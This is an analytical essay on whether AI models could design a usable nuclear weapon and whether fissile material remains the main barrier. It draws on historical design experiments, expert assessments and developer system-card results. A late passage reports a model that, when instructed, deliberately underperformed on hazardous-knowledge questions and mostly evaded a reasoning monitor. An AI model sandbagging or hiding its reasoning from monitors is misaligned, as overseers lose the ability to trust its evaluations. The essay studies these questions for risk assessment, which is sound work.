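# Could current AI models design a usable nuclear weapon, and does access to fissile material remain the main barrier?

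## The claim, and what a nuclear device requires

A nuclear weapon explodes by splitting the nuclei of heavy atoms in a chain reaction, which runs through a piece of uranium or plutonium in a tiny fraction of a second. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever acquired one. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in late 2022, governments, AI developers and scholars have asked whether a general-purpose AI model that can explain physics, write code and plan an engineering project could also help somebody build a nuclear weapon.

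A common answer is that current AI models add little to anyone's ability to build a nuclear weapon, and two reasons are usually given together. The design premise is that these models cannot produce a usable design, meaning one complete and correct enough that a competent team with the material could build a working device from it. The materials premise is that fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion, is the binding constraint, meaning the step that limits the outcome, so help with other steps changes little while that constraint holds.

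The design premise is about what models are able to do, and a model's refusal to discuss weapons doesn't show whether it could design one. The answer may also change within a few years, since a fair assessment of 2024 models may be wrong about 2026 models, whereas the physics and heavy industry behind the materials premise change over decades.

The premise that current AI models cannot design a usable nuclear weapon and the premise that access to fissile material remains the main barrier could each be true while the other is false. If a model produced a flawless design, the first premise would be false, but the second would still hold because a group with no uranium or plutonium could not build the weapon. The second premise would be false for a government that already has separated plutonium, even if every current model were incapable of designing a weapon.

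Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, come close to the first of these cases. They warn that, in worst-case scenarios, the most capable AI systems may rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. Yet they also credit the difficulty of acquiring fissile material for much of the past success in catching secret programmes. They extrapolate from the general pace of AI progress rather than from any test of a model on weapon design, so their warning is a reason to keep checking the design premise but falls well short of showing that it has failed.

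Either premise alone is enough to conclude that AI help *with design* matters little. But even together, they do not establish that AI adds little to nuclear danger as a whole, because a model might help somebody get the material. Allison and Herzog also raise this possibility, suggesting that models may guide decisions about the industrial processes that produce it. If getting the material is the main barrier, AI help with that step would matter most.

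### Material, design, construction, concealment

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, an isotope (a variety of an element, distinguished by the weight of its nucleus) that cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium-235 can, but it makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Enrichment is the industrial process that raises its share. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5% or less. Uranium enriched to 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium, or HEU. The international convention on protecting nuclear material uses the same 20% threshold for its most sensitive category of enriched uranium, as Lackner and Kara (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, a paper from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP).

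Plutonium scarcely exists in nature. Reactors create it when uranium-238 in their fuel absorbs neutrons, and a chemical plant must then extract it from the spent fuel, which is dangerously radioactive. This extraction is called reprocessing, and its product is called separated plutonium. Making either plutonium or highly enriched uranium requires industrial-scale facilities. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard scholar of nuclear security, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that making either material is beyond any plausible terrorist group, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said that more than 90% of the work and money in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, went into producing the material, and the rest went into designing and building the bomb.

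Obtaining fissile material is one of several steps in making a nuclear weapon. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001), excerpted from a 1998 handbook, lists what any state or group must do: develop or obtain a design, produce or obtain the fissile material and shape it, make or buy the remaining parts, check that everything works separately and together, and assemble the weapon. The list is old, but AI has not removed any of its steps. They fall roughly into obtaining material, designing and building, which overlap in practice because a design has to suit the material the builders get.

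Building a weapon is harder than people in this debate usually assume. Iraq had money, laboratories and trained staff, and it spent several years on the non-nuclear parts of a weapon. The Carnegie handbook records that it had not succeeded by the time of the 1991 Gulf War.

Builders have to conceal every stage to avoid being stopped, and some stages are harder to hide than others. Enrichment and reprocessing produce detectable emissions or need large, visible plants, as Allison and Herzog explain, while the final step of turning the material into a weapon can take place in small laboratories or at scattered sites. Inspectors and intelligence services have therefore concentrated on the material, because the need to obtain it both hinders a weapons program and can expose it. A thief does not have to hide a factory, but the owner of the stolen material may notice the loss and start a search.

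None of this applies to a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, without a nuclear explosion. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a chapter in an assessment written for the US government, rates the technical barriers to such a device as much lower, and the radioactive sources it needs as more available and often less secure. Claims about AI and "nuclear terrorism" sometimes fail to distinguish dirty bombs from nuclear weapons.

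### What a "schematic" can be

Someone who reports that a chatbot produced a bomb schematic could mean any of four things, which differ greatly in what they would let a person do.

The simplest kind of design is the textbook diagram, a labelled sketch of how a type of weapon works in principle. Encyclopaedias have printed these for decades. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study of AI and weapons of mass destruction, describes the underlying science as rather simple and well documented in open literature. A model that reproduces such a diagram has shown little more than the ability to retrieve published information.

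In a calculated physics design, someone has gone beyond a sketch and calculated that a particular arrangement should explode, and roughly how powerfully. This level is partly public, because governments keep their own calculations secret but the open literature has been enough for outsiders to attempt theirs. The Carnegie Endowment handbook mentions several American college students who arrived at plausible designs from unclassified information, and in the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s the US government set young physicists with no weapons background a similar task. The students never had to build anything, so "plausible" does not mean their designs were shown to work.

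Engineering drawings specify each part a workshop must make, its material, how exact it must be and how the parts fit together. States classify these details, while the underlying principles are public. Bajema and Zarka identify this split as a limit on what AI can do in the field, because a model learns from the data available to it.

The last kind is a tested design, which experiments have shown to behave as predicted. The evidence is in secret records and in the experience of the people who ran the tests. A model can at best substitute a prediction for that evidence.

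A *usable* design falls somewhere on this scale between the calculated physics design and the engineering drawings, and the exact point depends on the team. Experienced weapon engineers could fill in much that the design leaves out. Beginners would need nearly everything spelled out, and would still lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully write down. Any claim that a model can produce a usable design therefore includes an assumption about who is reading the output.

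Experts are guarded about whether AI could design a nuclear weapon. Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists, with between 20 and 42 answering each nuclear question. Most agreed that predictive AI, meaning specialised tools trained on curated data for one task, can help with weapon design if good data exist. They saw generative AI, such as ChatGPT, as a modest aid, and less useful for specialised or classified designs. Bajema and Zarka collected these opinions before September 2025 and did not test what models could produce. The responses make the claim plausible but do not establish it for the models of late 2026.

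### Which actor, and which device

Whether AI can design a nuclear weapon depends on which of two very different products is meant. A crude device is a simple, heavy and unreliable nuclear explosive. The National Academies call it an improvised nuclear device and expect it to have a low and unpredictable explosive force and to be prone to accidental detonation. Despite its crude engineering, they expect that it could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people in a major city. A deliverable weapon, the kind a military wants, is dependable and safe to store, and a missile warhead must also be compact and tough enough to survive the flight. An AI model might be of some use for a crude device and of no use for a missile warhead. The reverse might be true if the user were a weapons laboratory with its own secret data.

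Worries about chatbots most often involve a lone person, who is the least likely to succeed. Such a person has no fissile material, cannot make any, and would have to work alone across several trades. Even official statements that treat a crude device as possible assume more than one person. In 1977 the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which the National Academies quote, wrote that a "small group of people" could possibly design one if they were supplied with the fissile material.

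A terrorist group can recruit specialists and divide the labour, but it cannot run an enrichment plant in secret. It must therefore steal or buy fissile material, or find a state willing to help, and it could realistically build a crude device at most. Whether AI would help such a group with design depends on how much the group already knows. Many of the experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not put the answers into practice.

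A state without nuclear weapons faces a similar order of difficulties, but the scale of what it can do is quite different. The Carnegie Endowment handbook describes drawing a blueprint for an early type of bomb as within reach of most contemporary states, and building a reliable military weapon as a much bigger undertaking that requires a technical team, special facilities and steady funding. Such a state can try to produce its own fissile material, at great cost and with a serious risk of discovery. Bajema and Zarka think AI could help less experienced states sort through technical data or reverse-engineer a design, but would be of limited use to advanced nuclear states, which optimised their designs long ago.

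The materials premise is weaker for a state that has no weapons but holds HEU or separated plutonium for research or for its power reactors. Such a state has already done the hardest part, openly and perhaps for entirely peaceful reasons. It would still have to make the political decision to build a weapon, remove the material from inspectors' oversight, and then design and construct the device, which is the work outsiders find hardest to observe. If AI shortened that work, other governments would have less time to react. For this state, the argument depends mostly on the design premise, and the scarcity of fissile material elsewhere offers little reassurance.

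### Who holds the materials premise

There is near-consensus that access to fissile material is the main barrier for terrorists. Lackner and Kara write that for a non-state actor, "access to nuclear materials is generally considered to be the main bottleneck". *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies the main bottleneck as "access to high-quality nuclear material rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge".

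Those two statements are not fully independent. The Forum funded the workshops that led to the VCDNP paper, and both documents report on the same series of meetings. The Forum's members also have an interest in the conclusion, since it suggests to them that effort might go into the defences of nuclear facilities more than into the capabilities of AI models. But the National Academies, with no such stake, had already found in 2024 that the most significant barrier to an improvised device is acquiring enough fissile material, and had said explicitly that expertise is not. The view also long predates current AI models. Lackner and Kara cite Wier and Bunn's *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (2006), an attempt to judge how hard it would be for terrorists to acquire, construct and detonate a device.

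Part of the reasoning behind this consensus weakens the case for the design premise, at least for crude devices, though advocates of the combined claim seldom notice this. These experts see material as the main obstacle partly because they think a crude design is comparatively attainable. Lackner and Kara accept that a non-state actor might manage to build a crude device from information that is already public. If capable people can get that far with public information, it is harder to be confident that a model trained on much of the same information never will.

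The same openness limits how much would change if a model succeeded. Uplift is what a person can achieve with an AI model beyond what other available sources already allow. A team that could have worked out a crude design from published physics would save time and perhaps need fewer specialists if a model did it for them. A team that could not have done so would gain more at the design stage, but the same inexperienced people would then have to obtain the material and build the device.

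## What people have designed from public information

How much an AI model helps depends on how far people could already get without one. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s measured this unusually directly.

### The Nth Country Experiment

France became the fourth nuclear power when it tested its first bomb in 1960, and American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", meaning any further country that got the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Nobody knew how much American secrecy helped to prevent this. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs US nuclear weapons, set up an experiment to help find out. Most of what the public knows about it comes from documents collected by the National Security Archive (2025), a research organisation that gets government records declassified and publishes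 them.

Livermore began the experiment in May 1964 with two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. None of them had worked on weapons. They were told to design an explosive of "militarily significant" force which, in small numbers, would give a small nation real influence in its foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified and ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but they had to avoid classified information.

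The laboratory allowed the physicists to communicate with the committee that monitored them only in writing, because managers feared that a raised eyebrow might tell the physicists they were on the right track. The isolation may not have been perfect. An appendix to the final report discusses what the three already knew about weapons and what they considered possible security leaks, both inside the laboratory and in print. Government reviewers blacked out the details, so outsiders can't judge how much any leak helped.

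Dobson and Pipkorn chose to design a plutonium weapon. They acknowledged that they could have finished a uranium weapon of the Hiroshima type much sooner, but they thought plutonium had more potential for later development and found the harder problem more appealing. In a critique of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain called this a logical choice for scientists, but noted that the rulers of a real Nth country might have cared more about quick results. Such people could therefore have designed some kind of nuclear explosive in less time than the experiment took.

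Livermore had planned for the project to take one year. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965, finished the draft of its final report in December 1966 and put the design through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The work took about three person-years, and nobody built the device or any part of it.

Dobson and Selden did not learn how well they had done until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited their report, told them that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The device was too big for a missile, but an aeroplane or a truck could have carried it. Their report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make it. A State Department official who had attended a briefing told colleagues that the weapon design was "workable".

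Frank's opinion deserves a lot of weight because he had played a central role in designing the warhead for the Polaris missile and could compare the young physicists' work with real weapons. But his verdict became public through what Dobson told journalists decades later, and the official conclusions on whether the design was practicable are still secret. His verdict was also a prediction about a device that existed only on paper. Dobson and Selden believed that their design was credible without a test. But they wrote that, without testing, they saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the far more powerful kind that also draws energy from nuclear fusion.

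Asked at one of the briefings whether any three physicists could have succeeded, Frank suggested that they could not. The laboratory hired physicists selectively and was stricter still with postdoctoral researchers, and its best candidates had already shown that they could do independent research. The three experimenters were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew that a bomb could be built and had two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. An equally able team today would also have far better computers and another sixty years of publications, so it ought to need less time than Dobson and Selden did, even without an AI model.

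The report also included a rough budget for the imaginary country, and the main expense was producing the plutonium. The National Security Archive quotes an estimate of $60 million, in the money of the time, for the reactor and processing plants, and about $10 million a year to run them, including the salaries of several hundred people. The design had taken three person-years, so an AI model that did all of it would have saved the country less labour than its plutonium plants would use in a week.

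### The student at Princeton

A decade later John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate physics student at Princeton, tried something similar on his own. He had read about Theodore Taylor, a former weapon designer who argued that the only real obstacle to a crude bomb, even for terrorists, was getting the fissile material. Phillips reasoned that if an average student could design a bomb on paper, the government would have to guard plutonium better. The physicist Freeman Dyson agreed to supervise him on condition that he would give him no classified information. Phillips worked through the physics, read declassified reports and telephoned companies under false pretences to get the rest. He handed in his paper in May 1976.

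Dyson gave Phillips's student paper an A, but the grade did not mean the design would work. According to Lange's column *Rally 'Round the Cannon* in Princeton's alumni magazine, Phillips had to guess at one important part of the design, and people on campus argued for months over whether it would work. Dyson later wrote that Phillips had mastered the relevant physics quickly and competently, but that his sketch was so rough that asking whether it would explode was meaningless. Dyson was frightened by how easily a twenty-year-old had collected the information.

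Dobson and Selden produced a design detailed enough for an expert to judge, and the expert judged it good. Phillips showed only that one bright student could assemble most of the ingredients of a design in a short time. His paper went beyond a textbook diagram but fell short of a complete physics design, so it is not evidence that an undergraduate could produce a usable one.

People also exaggerated the story as they repeated it. Dyson took the paper out of circulation and the government never seized it, but Time reported that the federal government had to classify it. Lange describes the Pakistani approach as a telephone call asking for a copy, which Phillips politely refused to provide, while Time reported that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap him. Some newspapers implied that he had built a bomb.

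### Secret from the moment it is created

The US government has both published and withheld information about the bomb since 1945. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it issued the Smyth report, a technical history of the Manhattan Project from which officials had cut a good deal for security. Physics Today's *A Tale of Openness and Secrecy* describes how a group of physicists in Pennsylvania used the report and prewar scientific papers to prepare seminars on the bomb. None of them was an expert in the topics, and they wanted to show that the work didn't require expertise.

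The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of fissile material, and on the use of that material for energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. The definition does not depend on who produced the information or where they found it, so officials have treated a design that a private citizen works out from library books as "born classified", meaning secret from the moment it is created. Livermore gave its young physicists clearances for weapon secrets, even though they were forbidden to look at classified information, because anything useful they wrote would be classified.

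In 1979, the government tried to enforce the rule against *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Howard Morland, a journalist and anti-nuclear activist, had written an article for it explaining what he believed to be the secret of the hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that the article still revealed Restricted Data and would help others build such a bomb, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*.

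Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March 1979 and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. He knew of no American court that had restrained a publication in this way before, and he accepted that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press. But he thought a mistaken ruling for the magazine "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", according to *U.S. v. The Progressive*, an encyclopedia account of the case. Warren noted in a later *Memorandum and Order* that he had heard the defendants' request to lift the injunction in a closed session that June. The government ultimately lost and Morland published his article, but the courts never settled whether the born-classified rule can stop a citizen from publishing his own deductions.

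Morland's article explained how a hydrogen bomb works but fell far short of a design, although it is sometimes taken as proof that amateurs can design one. Dobson and Selden, who had doctorates and the use of a laboratory's computers, had said that they could not produce a credible thermonuclear design without testing. Morland's case suggests that the government cannot rely on keeping a general principle secret once enough related material is public, because a determined outsider may be able to reconstruct it.

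Restricted Data also makes the design premise hard to test in public. The people best able to judge whether a design would work have usually held clearances, so they cannot openly confirm or correct it. Frank told his audiences that the only unclassified facts about the Livermore experiment were that the team had used no classified sources and that it had succeeded. Everything an outsider would need to verify that success was secret. Claims that an AI model has or has not produced a correct weapon design are hard to check for the same reason.

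### What weapon experts concluded about small groups

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Proliferation and Safeguards* (1977) found that a small group supplied with fissile material could possibly design a crude device. The report treats terrorists and states separately and is still the clearest public statement of how many people each would need. For the terrorist case, the office also assumed that the group could spend a fraction of a million dollars and had never seen classified literature. The group would need at least one person able to search and understand the technical literature in several fields, and a jack-of-all-trades technician.

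The office attached several warnings to this estimate. The group would probably be unable to predict the force of the explosion accurately. The device might fail completely because of a mistake in design or construction, and a careless or incompetent member might be badly hurt or killed. The office still saw a "clear possibility" that a clever and competent group would obtain a significant nuclear explosion. The two-person minimum was its estimate of the least that might be enough for a device that might work, and quoting that figure alone leaves out most of the finding.

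The office thought a government would need much more to build a reliable weapon with a predictable force without a nuclear test. It would need more than a dozen well-trained and very competent people with experience in several fields, a site for testing conventional explosives, and support from an established scientific and technical organisation. If they did everything properly, they might succeed in about two years for a few tens of millions of dollars, excluding the fissile material. A dozen people working for two years is 24 person-years, or eight times the labour of the Livermore design. Much of the difference presumably comes from building the weapon and proving its parts. The office also expected a national effort to depend more on the strengths and weaknesses of the people involved than on the details of the country's technology.

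Carson Mark of Los Alamos, who had chaired the office's task force on weapons, and Theodore Taylor, a member whose warnings had inspired Phillips, later wrote *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?* with three colleagues for the Nuclear Control Institute. They ruled out a "fly-by-night terrorist group" building a sophisticated device. They could imagine a team building one within a nationally supported programme that gave it resources, facilities and an established place to work for as long as it needed. They could also imagine a hostile government training such a team for a terrorist group.

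Their judgment is about sophisticated devices, not the crude kind that the Office of Technology Assessment had considered possible. The University of Vermont's *Nuclear Devices Are Beyond the Abilities of Terrorists*, a brief for student debaters, nevertheless uses the passage to support the sweeping claim in its title.

Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier came to a similar view after the attacks of September 2001 made the question urgent again. In *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005), they judged it very plausible that a "small but dedicated and resourceful" group could design and build at least a crude bomb. In a technical study a year later, Wier and Bunn examined the physics, materials and basics of weapon design, and described a group able to build a bomb as well organised and sophisticated. They warned against exaggerating the danger and thought a nuclear attack might be among the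 hardest missions terrorists could attempt, but they found little ground for confidence that a highly capable group would fail once it had enough nuclear material.

These assessments agree, but they are not independent. Selden, who had helped to design the Livermore weapon, sat on the 1977 task force with Mark and Taylor. Taylor also campaigned for stricter control of fissile material and encouraged Phillips to go public. So a handful of people who knew one another produced much of the early evidence, and some of them wanted governments to take the danger more seriously. They were also among the few who knew from experience what a working weapon requires, and Selden at least did not think it was easy. Many years later he said that a terrorist group could certainly do it "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

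In the 1970s Taylor called the danger immediate and suggested that in another ten or fifteen years it might be too late to prevent the making of a few bombs. Sceptics can point out that half a century has passed without a terrorist nuclear bomb. Taylor was wrong about the timing, but that doesn't show he was wrong about design, because a group that never obtains the material never finds out whether it could have designed the weapon.

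### Trained people, and everybody else

Secrecy about design does not seem to have been the main barrier for trained people, even in the 1960s. The evidence is thin but consistent. It comes from one experiment with a carefully chosen team, whose device nobody built, and from the opinions of experts who cannot publish their reasons. A government with a nuclear industry could hire people as good as Dobson and Selden.

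The Livermore experiment provides much less evidence about people without this training, because nobody gave them the same task. Even Phillips, the nearest thing to an amateur, was a physics student at a leading university with a famous physicist as his supervisor. AI help with design could matter even though capable people never needed it, because a model might substitute for the training and let many more people do what once took a physicist from the top quarter of American PhDs.

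In 1977, the Office of Technology Assessment thought a group would need at least two people, one to search and understand the technical literature in several fields and a technician to do the physical work. A language model might help most with the first role, since today's models are good at finding and explaining such literature. But a person who understood the literature would also have some chance of noticing a wrong calculation. A group that left all of this to a model would have no one able to catch its mistakes, and the office had warned that a faulty design could make the device a total failure.

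At the briefings, Frank addressed the belief, common after the Second World War, that the secret of the bomb could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would find it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding, much of it tacit. Unlike a blueprint, a model can answer questions, so the comparison may understate how much AI could help. Testing this would mean repeating the Livermore experiment with untrained people, giving half of them a model and the rest only a library and the internet, and asking weapon designers to grade the results. Under the Restricted Data rule, any successful design from either group would be secret as soon as it was written down.

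## What tests of AI models have found

In published tests, developers have given their models multiple-choice questions on nuclear subjects, and OpenAI has had specialists question one model and rate how dangerous its answers were. The US government has tested other models in secret. No published test has repeated the Livermore experiment by asking a model for a complete weapon design and having a weapon designer assess it, so the published results are only indirect evidence of whether a model could design a usable weapon.

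Most of these results appear in system cards, the reports that developers publish on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. An early one covered GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI had red-teamed the model for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that testers tried to get harmful help from it. The company concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough by itself for anyone to acquire such weapons, because they would also need equipment and materials that export controls and licensing make hard to get. It accepted that the model could change what information was available to them, especially compared with ordinary search tools. The first part of this conclusion relies on the ordinary premise that materials are hard to get. It would hold even if GPT-4 could produce a perfect bomb design, so it does not show what the model could do.

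### OpenAI's test of o1

OpenAI looked at nuclear ability more closely in o1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reported the results on 5 December 2024. They are old by now, but they include the judgement of specialists who had talked to the model. OpenAI's next nuclear tests did not include such judgements.

OpenAI asked nine specialists in radiological and nuclear matters to judge whether a version of its o1 model could help somebody create a radiological or nuclear weapon. A senior member of OpenAI's national security team found the specialists, and the company screened them for experience in industry and government. They learned OpenAI's risk scale, which runs from Low through Medium and High to Critical, and took a 20-question quiz to confirm that they understood it. Then they held free-form conversations with the model, which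 OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests and did not release.

Raters first gave four of the 42 conversations a High rating. That rating triggered a review by additional experts, who lowered all four to Low or Medium. The final count was 32 Low and 10 Medium. OpenAI published neither the conversations nor the reasons for changing the four ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether the original or revised ratings were more accurate.

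The amount of help a Medium rating implies is unclear. In the card's biological section, OpenAI rated o1 Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, though it could not enable non-experts to create one. If the nuclear specialists used the word in a similar sense, the unrestricted model gave a knowledgeable person some real help in about a quarter of the conversations. That help may have concerned dirty bombs, since OpenAI grouped radiological and nuclear weapons together and did not say which the ten conversations were about.

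OpenAI nevertheless gave o1 an overall rating of Low for radiological and nuclear weapons. The released version had refused every prompt rated Medium or High, and the company concluded that it "cannot meaningfully assist in the development of radiological or nuclear weapons". That conclusion applies to a product with working safeguards. The ten Medium conversations are better evidence of whether a model is able to design a weapon. But no conversation kept a High rating, which is hard to imagine if one of them had produced a usable design.

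Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions for the same evaluation. The first has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics that matter for the spread of weapons, such as enrichment technology, theft of material and weapons physics. The released o1 beat GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by 20% on this set. The second has 87 harder questions that require expert and tacit knowledge, connections between fields and extra calculation. o1 scored 70% on this set.

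The 70% score is hard to interpret as a measure of weapon-design ability. Most topics in the harder set concern radioactive sources, dirty bombs or sabotage. Only two of the topics OpenAI lists, developing enrichment technology and developing improvised nuclear devices, are directly about making a nuclear weapon, and the company gave no separate score for either. It also gave no human score for comparison, although it did so for several biology tests in the same card. The questions were also multiple-choice, so the correct answer was among the options, whereas Dobson and Selden had to work out for themselves which questions to ask.

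### The results of February 2025

OpenAI used Hecla's questions again less than three months later. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, dated 25 February 2025, covers a system that searches the web and writes research reports. The system scored 74% on the 87 harder questions, the highest result OpenAI had recorded on them, and did about 3% better than o1 on the general set. The gap between 70% and 74% is three or four questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, dated two days later, reports that GPT-4.5 did 9% better than GPT-4o on the harder questions and roughly matched o3-mini, a smaller model, on the general ones.

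Apart from GPT-4o, the models in the deep research comparison all scored about the same on the general questions. They may all have lacked the same knowledge, or the questions may have been poorly suited to distinguishing good models from better ones. Web access didn't give deep research the answers, because OpenAI wrote the questions in-house and they could not be found online. Deep research's small gain over o1 therefore doesn't show how much a model can learn about weapons by searching.

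OpenAI ran only the two question sets on deep research and GPT-4.5, and did not have specialists hold and rate conversations with them. This was less testing than it had done on o1, yet its conclusion was broader. In December it had said that the released version of o1 could not meaningfully help with radiological or nuclear weapons. In February it said the same of both newer systems, without limiting the claim to versions with safeguards. It repeated that the assessment was "limited by what we can test".

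OpenAI added in the February cards that anyone judging a model's contribution to nuclear risk should consider how much depends on physical steps, because access to fissile material and the plants that make it is tightly controlled, expensive and difficult to conceal. This repeats the materials premise, which may well be right but is not evidence of what GPT-4.5 can design. A reader who takes OpenAI's paragraph as a single verdict may attribute to the tests reassurance that comes from guards and export controls.

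### Why a low score can hide ability

A model that refuses a question may still know the answer, so a low test score can reflect refusal rather than ignorance. The clearest figures come from biology. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 a set of long questions on the five stages of creating a biological threat, and the released version scored 0% at every stage because it refused to answer. The version without safety training scored 59% at one stage, between 19% and 28% at three others, and 0% at the remaining one.

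Refusals can also distort a score without reducing it to zero. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 63.33% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the tacit knowledge behind biological threats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also gives an adjusted score of 90%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer. The benchmark for experts is 80%, which falls between the two scores. Astra's true ability probably lies somewhere between them too, since it might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

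Refusals seem to have mattered less in the nuclear tests. OpenAI found that o1 scored about the same on the 87 harder questions with and without its safety training, perhaps because a multiple-choice question looks less like a dangerous request than a question asking for a procedure. OpenAI described nuclear scores only for the released versions of deep research and GPT-4.5, so nobody can make the same comparison for those models.

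Tests may also understate what a model can do. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi complained that OpenAI had largely tested an earlier and weaker version of o1 than the one it released. He thought the scores on many of the tests for dangerous abilities were too poor to take seriously, even for that version, though he was criticizing those tests in general and not the nuclear part. OpenAI also called its results a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out abilities that its tests had missed. A group trying to build a bomb would have months to use a model, and OpenAI said that people might get more from one over weeks or months than in a short trial.

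Some newer models can deliberately do badly on tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, and the experiment doesn't show that any model has hidden nuclear knowledge. But it does mean that a low score on a future nuclear test would need more checking than a low score in 2024 did.

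### Testing against secret answers

OpenAI acknowledged in all three system cards with nuclear results that it could not assess certain steps in developing a weapon, because it had used no classified information or Restricted Data. It said a comprehensive test would need the collaboration of the US Department of Energy.

Tests of weapons knowledge are difficult to mark. A nuclear engineer can check an answer on reactor physics against the open literature, but an answer about weapons that is wrong in an important detail could look convincing to anyone without a clearance, including the person who wrote the question.

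Biologists face less of this problem and can publish more. For one set of virology questions, OpenAI cites an average score of 22.1% among 36 human experts, against 55.78% for Astra. OpenAI also published scores from SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation that tested Astra separately before its release. Readers can therefore compare Astra with human experts and OpenAI's results with SecureBio's, but they cannot make either comparison for OpenAI's nuclear results.

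Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, turned to the US government for testing. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could misuse it for nuclear purposes. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

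NNSA staff continued testing Claude models in a secure environment for a year. Anthropic said in 2025 that the two organizations then began developing safeguards together, including a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations as worrying or harmless. Anthropic's account includes accuracy figures for the classifier but no findings about what Claude can do. It doesn't identify the models the NNSA tested after Claude 3 Sonnet, describe the questions, or report how good the answers were.

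Anthropic itself may not know all of this. The NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs to look for in conversations, written at a classification level that allowed it to be shared. The agency had to keep other information secret and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so they tested the classifier on invented conversations. This was possible because a classifier only has to recognise a worrying topic. The same approach wouldn't work for a public test of design ability, which would have to include the correct answers.

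NNSA was never likely to publish a finding on Claude's capability, whatever the tests showed. If Claude had produced a workable weapon design, it would have been Restricted Data as soon as it appeared, and the government would have had good reason not to publicize that a commercial product could do this. If Claude had made mistakes, a public list of them would have helped others avoid them. The lack of published findings is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

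Anthropic's actions since the tests began are ambiguous evidence of what they found. The company kept releasing new models while the tests went on, which suggests that the NNSA had not reported a danger that Anthropic considered unmanageable. But Anthropic might have done the same if Claude gave experts modest help and the company trusted its safeguards to block that help. Its work on a classifier does not necessarily mean that the tests found a danger, since a cautious developer might want one before its models could do much harm.

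### What the 2026 system cards cover

System cards may have newer results, but their ratings can mislead. Developers often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as CBRN, and a rating for the whole group may reflect only part of it. OpenAI rated o1 Medium for chemical and biological threats and Low for radiological and nuclear ones, but gave its models an overall rating of Medium for CBRN. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* also gives a Medium rating for CBRN, and readers cannot tell from that rating how much information about nuclear weapons o3-mini could provide.

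A test's name can also suggest that it covers nuclear weapons when it mostly or entirely covers other risks. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) evaluations, but its scenarios focus on biological risks. A published summary of that section lists trials of help with acquiring biological weapons, virology tasks and attempts to get round the screening of DNA orders, but no nuclear test. The 3,668 questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark, cover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as OpenAI notes, so a score on it doesn't measure nuclear knowledge.

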